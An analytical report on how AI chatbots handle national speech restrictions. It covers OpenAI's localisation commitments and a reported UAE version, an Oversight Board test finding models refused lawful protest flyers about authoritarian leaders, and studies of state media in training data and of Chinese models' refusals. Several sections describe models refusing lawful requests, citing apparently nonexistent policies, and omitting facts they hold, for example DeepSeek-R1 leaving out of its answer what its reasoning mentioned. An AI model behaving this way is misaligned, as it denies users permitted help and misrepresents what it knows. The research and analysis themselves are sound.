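In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). This raised the question of how far a government could customise the answers.

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026), OpenAI says that localizing consumer products such as ChatGPT may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI leaves something out for legal reasons, each answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds. Its one named pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, so it does little to test these promises.

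Suppose a user in Thailand asks for the arguments for and against the monarchy. OpenAI could make the answer more formal to suit local custom, but it could not drop the arguments against and present the rest as a complete answer. If Thai law required the omission, the answer would need a notice that it leaves out criticism of the monarchy because of the lèse-majesté law.

Even when a notice discloses that content has been removed, the omission changes the balance of facts in the answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, does not let localization override its main rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement omits that phrase, but it promises notices of removed content, which implies that OpenAI will sometimes remove it. The most sensible reading of the two documents is that OpenAI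 may leave out facts when a law requires it, but not merely because a government would prefer it.

OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer principles. The Model Spec does not limit the rule on notices to consumer products, but the February statement lists it only for those products, so it is unclear whether a bank's chatbot running on an OpenAI model would have to display a notice. OpenAI gives the rule "system" authority, which means that OpenAI can override it but customers and users can't.

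OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company will never use system messages, its own hidden instructions, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product. A filter outside the model could therefore remove an answer even if the model followed every rule in the Spec.

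Providers can most easily give an accurate notice of why an answer was blocked when a filter blocks it, because the software can record which rule it applied. A model that learned to refuse during post-training has no such record. The Oversight Board found that models sometimes justified refusals by citing general policies that, as far as it could tell, did not exist. Providers that want accurate notices therefore have a good reason to put legal restrictions in the serving stack, which would also make the restrictions easier to confine to one country.

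### The version for the United Arab Emirates

Also on 6 February, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was developing a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials said the country's government would use it. Unnamed people familiar with the project said OpenAI was tuning it to suit the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

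These accounts are compatible because the officials described who would use the chatbot and the unnamed sources described what it might write. The claim about the monarchy is about what the UAE wanted, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The details were still under discussion, and Albergotti wrote only that the finished version "may come with content restrictions".

OpenAI could supply this version without breaking its consumer promises if only officials used it. Those promises would offer little protection to a citizen who received a letter a ministry drafted with the chatbot. OpenAI's rules for all deployments would still apply, including bans on using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". These rules would prohibit some serious abuses, but probably not a chatbot that merely describes the monarchy favourably.

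Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, with changes where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti reports that OpenAI planned to tell them when a restriction applied. The article's hypothetical example is a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a question about gay rights might produce a message that the request violates local law. If the law banned only promotion, that response would block more than the law required, because asking about gay rights doesn't promote anything.

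OpenAI adapts its models through post-training because training a new model for each country would cost too much. It has business reasons to accommodate the UAE. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

Later announcements don't make clear whether OpenAI built the version that Semafor described. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI. The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), covers government permits, investment analysis, the oil company ADNOC and a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42. It doesn't mention a special version of ChatGPT or any speech restrictions.

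The government project helps officials check applications against regulations. It is already used for food imports, and officials make the final decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*) that the partnership had begun early in the year, which fits Semafor's report. However, a system for checking food permits is not evidence of how a chatbot would discuss the ruling family.

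The five-year agreement is more relevant to speech because it covers schools as well as government and business. A school's ChatGPT subscription would probably count as an organisation's account, for which OpenAI recommends but does not require its consumer principles. The contract or the school's administrators could therefore determine whether students receive notices.

OpenAI also offers business customers the option of running its model on computers inside the UAE. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reported that the service then supported only GPT-5.2 and lacked some features, such as image generation. Processing requests locally does not change the answers, but it puts the equipment under the jurisdiction of local courts and regulators.

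### What other providers tell their users

Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI, like OpenAI, instruct users not to violate local laws, according to the Oversight Board. The Board cites acceptable use policies from Anthropic and xAI, DeepSeek's terms of use, Google's rules for Gemini and Meta's use policy for its Llama 4 models.

These instructions cover what users do, so a person in Thailand who asks for a limerick mocking the king may break the provider's terms as well as risk prosecution. They don't cover what a provider will do if the Thai government asks it to stop the chatbot from writing such limericks. The Board concluded that it was unclear how AI companies handle conflicts between national laws and human rights, or what principles they apply.

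How a company can restrict answers also depends on how it offers its model. Meta lets others download Llama 4 and run it on their own systems, so it can enforce local rules on those copies only through the weights and the terms of use. DeepSeek's models can be downloaded too, but the company also runs its own chatbot, which has to follow China's rules. xAI's Grok replies publicly on X, which can hide a reply in one country, as it did in Turkey. When Claude or Gemini answers a user privately, there is no public post to hide, so any restriction has to take effect before or while the user reads the answer.

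### Do providers report government requests?

Search and social media companies have dealt with government demands for much longer than chatbot providers have. The Oversight Board points to public pages on which Meta, Google and X report some of the removal requests they receive. Some social media companies also developed policies on when to resist such requests, including through the Global Network Initiative, which publishes guidelines for technology companies.

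In July 2026, the Board urged AI companies to publish and explain their responses to government requests that affect model output, at every stage from training to everyday use. This suggests that such reporting was not yet standard practice. In its February statement, OpenAI promised to notify users but not to publish a record of government requests. Google and Meta could add chatbots to the reports they already publish, but the figures would be useful only if the companies counted requests about a model's answers separately from requests about search results or posts.

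The familiar format for reporting government requests would not always work for chatbots. A company can count the posts a government wants it to remove, but a single request to make a chatbot avoid a subject could affect millions of future answers. If the provider complied by adding a filter, it could publish the country, the legal basis and the number of answers blocked. If it changed the model's post-training instead, it could not count refusals this way, because no separate filter would record them. It could still ask the model the same questions before and after the change and publish both refusal rates.

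The Board also wants more detailed notices than OpenAI has promised. They would identify the country, the restriction, and whether it came from a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure. Meta took a similar but narrower step in 2024, when it followed the Board's advice and began telling users if it had removed their posts because of a government request.

Providers will find informal pressure the hardest to disclose, because revealing a meeting with officials could anger a government that can block their service. The public learned of Turkish officials' meeting with X from a government minister.

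## Do speech restrictions affect users in countries that do not have them?

In March 2026, AI models would usually write a protest flyer attacking the American president for a user in Australia, but several leading models refused to write the same flyer about the leader of China or the king of Thailand. The Oversight Board found this pattern in a test of ten models and warned of "censorship-by-proxy", in which a model extends one state's speech limits to users elsewhere. The test shows that some models treated leaders unequally, but not that speech laws were the reason. State control of the media can also affect answers abroad, because developers train their models on text that governments have written or censored.

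### How the Oversight Board tested the models

The ten models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board's researchers sent them seven requests:

- a flyer criticizing an authority, for use in a protest, and a limerick satirizing it
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the authority had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it
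- an argument that violence against the authority was justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The researchers repeated these requests for five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, they asked about a named leader, the leader's office, an institution such as the House of Lords or the Chinese Communist Party, and the government in general. With five repetitions, they made 14,000 requests. Technical failures eliminated 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

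The researchers wrote all their prompts in English and sent them from an Australian internet address. They also gave each model a short hidden instruction to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly, which should have made refusals less likely.

The Board defined refusal broadly. It counted a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral as a refusal, along with an opinion that gave both sides without a yes or no. The figures therefore include many deflections. People labelled 1,090 responses to develop software that then did most of the sorting. On a separate set of 390 responses, the software agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. Its ten errors, split evenly between missed refusals and responses wrongly counted as refusals, were too few and too balanced to have produced the main result.

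### What the models refused

| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and limericks was statistically significant. After allowing for variation between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27). For a model that refused 10% of requests about permissive jurisdictions, this implies a refusal rate of about 49% for restrictive ones, with a range of 23% to 75%. The interval is wide largely because there were only ten jurisdictions.

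The averages also hide large differences between models. The Board's text gives both refusal rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Flyers and limericks refused, permissive | Flyers and limericks refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
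| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused much more often than most models. Because the overall average was 34%, they must together have refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions.

The most informative comparison is between Google's two models. Both were subject to the same laws, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and the other refused none, so it is hard to argue that the law forced Google to refuse.

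Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles III, but none criticizing Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman or King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but none about Xi or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

Newer models have since superseded all ten, so the percentages describe chatbots from early 2026, not the ones people use now. The Board also shortened the model names, listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "Claude Sonnet 4" and Claude Opus 4.1 as "Claude Opus 4".

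### Taiwan, Turkey and some mislabelled rows

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above Turkey's. On average, the models refused about 24% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The two Claude models account for about 60% of that difference. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5%.

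Some of the Board's other figures for Taiwan appear under the wrong model names. Its table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan, but the text says this model refused no critical material. Swapping the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek rows, and of the two GPT rows, makes the table match the text. For example, DeepSeek-V3 would then have refused 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other four permissive jurisdictions, which averages to the 7% in the text. The appendix can't confirm this correction because it doesn't give refusal rates for individual models. The error does not affect the averages for Taiwan.

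Turkey is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that models reflect how speech laws are enforced. It has far more insult cases than Thailand, yet Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers about Erdoğan and only one of the five about the Thai king. When it refused to write flyers about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté. A model can learn about a law only from text, so how well known the law is may matter more than how often prosecutors use it.

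Even with Taiwan out of place, the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If refusal rates were unrelated to the two categories, the restrictive jurisdictions would rank this high only about once in 126 tries. But the Board didn't choose its jurisdictions at random, and they differ in many ways besides their speech laws.

### Is the law the cause?

Freedom House rates all five restrictive jurisdictions "not free" and all five permissive ones "free", so the study can't separate the effect of a speech law from the effect of living under an authoritarian government. Including a democracy that prosecutes people for insulting politicians, or an authoritarian state with few such laws, would have helped separate the two.

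Concern for protesters' safety could also produce this pattern. A flyer criticizing the crown prince could get someone in Riyadh imprisoned, so a model trained to avoid harm might refuse to write it even if it had learned nothing about which speech is permitted. The results partly support this explanation. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and protesters are more likely to use flyers. When models advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive jurisdictions. However, the Board warns that a model's explanation does not reliably show why it gave an answer.

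Speech laws would still matter if the model refused out of concern for users' safety. Criticizing the king is dangerous in Bangkok largely because Section 112 makes it a crime, so a model that refuses out of caution still gives the law an effect outside Thailand. Refusing is also a poor way to protect people, since a user in Australia doesn't face that danger and a user in Bangkok probably knows the risk already. The model could write the flyer and add a warning.

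Another problem is that the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the jurisdiction concerned, so the request about Xi described a protest in China. A model that developers call in this way normally receives only the text of the request, not the sender's location, so it could reasonably have assumed that the user was in China. The researchers' Australian address shows only that someone in a free country could receive the refusal, not that a model would refuse someone it knew to be in Australia.

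The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but it never tested such a request. Asking for a flyer about Xi Jinping for a protest in Brisbane would have been a better test of whether restrictions affect users in other countries, because the flyer would be lawful there. Another useful experiment would be to describe an imaginary country and change only whether it punishes insults to its president.

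The results also can't be applied directly to consumer chatbots. The Board tested the models through cloud services rather than consumer apps. Those apps have instructions, filters and location checks that could make them refuse more or fewer of the same requests. The results are more relevant to businesses that build products on these models.

The Board says it cannot identify the cause. It suggests developers' post-training probably explains the more consistent behaviour, while weaker patterns may come from associations in the training data. Companies may also have considered legal risks or government pressure. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, thinks insufficient checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship (Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*).

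"Censorship by proxy" therefore fairly describes what the user experiences, but it is misleading about the cause. It implies that a government is acting through the company, and the study does not show that any government asked for these refusals.

### What the models said about governments

The answers to the opinion questions make it less likely that the models simply favoured authoritarian leaders. When they answered yes or no, the models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. They were also less likely to find good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. Their answers on whether leaders had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups.

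When Llama 4 Maverick answered whether the user should support a restrictive government, its answer was always no, and it nearly always mentioned human rights. But it also found no good reasons to protest against Xi or Erdoğan, which looks more like caution about protest than sympathy for their governments.

These averages exclude refusals, so they depend heavily on a few models. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of the difference on support, while Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models accounted for most of the difference on protest. The DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese, which is less surprising given that DeepSeek has to follow Chinese content rules.

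The models responded more uniformly to requests for violent content. Six of the ten refused more than 97% of them, regardless of the country. The main exception was Grok 4 Fast, which refused 89% of violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% of those about permissive ones, though it had refused no flyers or limericks. Developers can evidently train most models to apply a rule consistently across countries.

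### How companies and outsiders responded

None of the companies has explained the differences when asked by the press. The Associated Press emailed several of them and got no immediate reply (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). The most important question is whether the companies trained their models to avoid these subjects, and only they know the answer.

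The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) points out that Meta funds the Board and that the Board can issue binding recommendations only to Meta. The Board was therefore judging competitors of the company that funds it. The money reaches the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research. The Board also commissioned an outside review from the consultancy Duco Advisors. The results did not favour Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick had one of the largest gaps.

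None of these three news reports quotes anyone who disputes the Board's method. The Board itself raised most of the strongest objections, which concern the cause, the choice of models and the small number of prompts. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza was less guarded in an interview that The Next Web quotes, saying there "seems to be extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders".

A company could test its own models for the same problem before each release, since the flyers and limericks took only 400 requests per model. A large gap between countries would not reveal the cause, but the company could then look for it in its training data and instructions, which outsiders cannot examine.

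### How state media gets into a model

A government can also influence what people abroad read without a chatbot refusing to answer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*) that state-controlled media already does this through training data. They ran five linked studies of China, then looked for the same pattern in other countries.

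The first study compared the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training, with two sets of Chinese state material. One set contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied the same source.

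More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the state's wording had spread elsewhere on the web, so excluding official websites would miss it.

There were about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. When the researchers searched for copied text from both sources, the state material produced 12 times as many matches as Wikipedia, which is a fairer comparison and still a very large difference.

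Companies don't publish the full training data of their commercial models, so the second study looked for traces of state media in the models' answers. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material, gave a model the first half of each and checked whether it completed the rest almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web text. The models were therefore probably trained on the state material or copies of it.

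### Does the material change the answers?

The third study was an experiment with Llama 2, an older Meta model whose original training data contained very little Chinese text. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on three kinds of Chinese text: news that followed government scripts, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and ordinary web pages. They then asked each copy about China's leaders and political system, and had another AI model judge whether the copy's answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

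All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of the questions asked in Chinese. The original model had answered that China was an autocratic country, but after retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China "a democratic country" and used the Communist Party term "people's democracy".

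The comparison between the three kinds of text suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. But the effect is probably smaller in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles at the end of its training, and the most recent text tends to influence a model more strongly. A commercial model's training mixes such articles with an enormous amount of other text.

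The effect was strongest in Chinese. Training on scripted news in simplified characters also changed answers in traditional characters, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages share some characters or word pieces with simplified Chinese, so the model can carry associations from one to another. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt had earlier compared answers in simplified and traditional characters. If state media affects both, the difference between them understates its total influence.

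### The same question in two languages

The fourth study asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, to hide their original languages. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more favourable to China. For GPT-3.5, they chose the one originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so the Chinese answers were not more positive about everything.

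The researchers used AI models as judges for a larger comparison:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company showed the larger difference. For several models, answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern.

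These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. Some of the differences are modest. In one pair Tang describes, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The Chinese answer is more favourable to the Chinese government, but it does not call China democratic.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. The study also looked at how people used ChatGPT for Chinese politics, and half of the requests in its sample were for text such as school essays and work documents. A favourable slant can therefore end up in work that people hand in or publish, with no sign of where it came from.

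The sixth study covered 37 countries in which at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live. A country's own media are more likely to dominate the text in its language when this condition is met. Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam qualify, but Arabic-speaking countries do not because their language is so widely shared. The researchers compared answers in each language with answers in English, using 4,941 prompts and a press freedom index. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for the comparison instead of English, so it was not just a peculiarity of English text.

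The commercial models in the paper are old, but the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that they repeated their analyses with newer ones. GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, so two years of model development had evidently not removed it.

This influence depends on the language of the question rather than the user's location. A Vietnamese speaker in Paris who asks about Vietnam's government in Vietnamese may get a more favourable answer than a neighbour who asks in French. French law doesn't restrict either answer, and neither person has reason to suspect a difference. Emigrants who left partly to escape state media could encounter the same material through an American chatbot.

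### How strong is the case against state media?

The link across countries is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, history and how much text exists in their languages. People writing in a national language may also be more sympathetic to their government than foreigners, even where nobody censors them. The experiment with Llama 2 supports this last explanation to some extent, because ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable to the government. However, some of that text may reflect censorship.

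Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and they rely on the combined evidence. That is reasonable because the studies have different weaknesses. The Llama 2 experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, but it does not establish that this happened in ChatGPT. Commercial models do answer differently in different languages, though the comparisons do not identify the cause. Together with the memorized phrases, these findings make state media a likely cause of at least part of the difference. The size of that part is unknown because no one outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state material and compare the answers.

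Post-training that makes a model cautious about protest and political risk explains the refusals the Oversight Board received better than this research does. The Board wrote its requests in English, where Chinese state media should have less influence. State media also makes answers more favourable to a government, but the models the Board tested were less likely to support restrictive governments in English than permissive ones. A model that criticizes Xi's human rights record but won't write a flyer about it has probably not absorbed state propaganda.

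Neither study found that a government had set out to influence American models. Waight and colleagues describe the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government wrote its news scripts for Chinese readers, and developers collected them along with the rest of the web. The researchers expect this to change, since governments now know that what they publish can end up in a chatbot's answers. State media also has an advantage over independent newspapers because its articles are usually free to read and copy. Many newspapers charge for access, and some, including the New York Times, have sued AI companies for using their work.

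Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona who worked on neither study, told Tang that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources, and could test their models in many languages. Removing copies is difficult. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but pages that repeat a government script can differ in their headlines, advertisements and surrounding text.

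A company could also hide the problem without fixing it by having its software translate every question into English before the model answers. The differences between languages would largely disappear, and outsiders would lose the easiest way to detect the influence of state media, but the state media material would still be in the training data.

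## What do chatbots built under strict content rules refuse to say?

Chinese chatbots are most likely to refuse when a user wants help organising people in China, even for a lawful activity that supports the government. They also refuse many requests for ordinary criticism. But counting refusals misses much of what they withhold, because they can also change the subject, leave out awkward facts or repeat the official account.

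### The same request in different countries

Liu and colleagues ran the most informative experiment because they changed one feature of a request at a time. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

The 216 political requests were written as if from an ordinary citizen, and all were lawful and peaceful. One set concerned a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan. Other versions set the same request in Lyon and Marseille, or in two invented towns, Riverton and Oakvale. The citizen supported or opposed the policy, and wanted help either organising a group activity, such as a petition or a strike, or researching and writing alone. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and their classifications closely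 matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

These are the shares of English requests that the models refused:

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

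Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests about foreign democracies. They treated invented towns much like foreign cities, so naming a place does not explain the gap. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, Kimi declined and pointed the user to official channels.

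American models also refused more often when the request was about China. This fits the Oversight Board's finding that several of them would not write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping.

### Organising matters more than criticism

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether the user wanted to organise people than on whether the user opposed the government:

| Request to a Chinese model | Supporting the government | Opposing the government |
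|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organising others | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

On average, the refusal rate rose by 27 points when a request involved organising people and by 15 points when it involved opposing a government. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of a government. Part of the organising effect may apply to group activities in general, but requests to organise something non-political, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 points.

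Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that human censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to gather. Joining a protest is dangerous if few others come, so people wait for signs that others will. A large rally for any cause gives them that sign, so a government that fears protest has reason to be wary even of rallies by its supporters.

American models followed a different pattern, in which organising raised refusals by about 7 points when it supported the government and by about 22 points when it opposed the government. This looks more like concern for the user's safety, because organising against the Chinese government is much more dangerous than organising for it.

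As well as refusing requests about organising, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests in which a citizen working alone opposed a government's policy. That figure is an average across China, foreign democracies and invented places, so the rate for criticism of China's own government is probably higher.

Liu and colleagues asked the models in Chinese to label the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone. Doubao declined 62 of the 432 labelling requests, and all 62 were about organising political activity in China. The models could therefore distinguish criticism from organising, so confusing the two does not explain why they refused criticism.

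The researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Organising had almost the same effect, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models deflected more often, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese, although it remains smaller than in English. Liu and colleagues describe the classification of the Chinese answers as preliminary.

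### Do Chinese models refuse more than American ones?

The answer depends on which requests and models researchers compare. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared 58 requests that would help an authoritarian ruler, for example to rig an election or censor the press, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as help with hacking. The gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests.

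That difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them would produce a difference at least as large. The difference also disappears if the comparison leaves out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two most permissive American models. The choice of requests also weakens the comparison, because American companies, too, have good reason to train a model not to help rig an election. A high refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model will keep refusing when a user rewords the request.

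The gap is much clearer when users ask about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3%.

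In the supplement to their paper, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan refused most often on questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models were similar. China protects its leaders from criticism, but the questions about leaders only asked the model to introduce people such as Xi Jinping, and official biographies provide a safe answer.

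Some refusals had no obvious link to politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

All nine models date from 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the sensitivity to China has lasted, although they asked chatbots for help with political activities rather than for facts.

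### Telling a refusal from ignorance

A chatbot can fail to inform a user in several ways, and each needs its own test:

| What the user receives | How researchers detect it | A common error |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | They look for standard phrases or error messages, or have a person or another model read the answer | Counting an honest "I don't know" |
| A deflection | A reader judges whether the answer gave the help requested | Counting it as an answer |
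| An omission | They compare the answer with a list of expected facts, or with what other models mention | Mistaking a short answer for suppression |
| The official account | A reader compares the answer with the documented record | Overlooking it because the answer is fluent and on topic |
| A mistake from ignorance | They check whether the model knows the fact in another setting, or makes similar mistakes on harmless subjects | Counting it as suppression |

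*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* measured both refusals and omissions. The researchers asked 14 models, since superseded, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and collected 156,486 answers. Another model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as descriptions of the wrong person. The researchers did not count the wrong-person answers as refusals, since a company is unlikely to train its model to invent biographies.

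They then used the form of a refusal to guess where it came from. An error message, or the same reply to many questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal in fresh words more likely comes from the model's training. The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, often gave stock replies. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of a former American president, YandexGPT said that many websites had information on him and offered a link to a search page. Both models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia.

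Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to decide what a good answer should include. The study treated a fact, such as an accusation that a leader had committed a particular crime, as expected if at least 80% of the models mentioned it, and counted an omission when a model left it out. This method works poorly for China because only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any crime-related fact that enough models mentioned. Most of the models were Western, so the method may also exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

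Even with those limits, Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan is a useful example. It seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out expected facts about them relatively often. It would have ranked as one of the more open Chinese models on a test that counted only refusals.

Pan and Xu also looked for withheld information by measuring the length of answers, excluding refusals, and by counting answers that missed the key facts entirely. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 400 characters on the full set of questions and about 590 on the 30 least sensitive ones, while GPT-4o's average differed much less between the two sets. DeepSeek's rate of missing the key facts was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The American models' rate gives a rough idea of how often a model fails through ignorance alone.

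Some of these answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Another answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall blocking system and said that the government managed the internet lawfully. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

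The last answer could simply reflect missing training data, perhaps because censors had removed accurate text about Liu Xiaobo before the developer collected the data. DeepSeek-R1 provides more convincing evidence that a model can omit information it has. It sometimes mentioned a topic in its written reasoning but avoided it in its answer, which missing data cannot easily explain.

### Two very different figures for DeepSeek-R1

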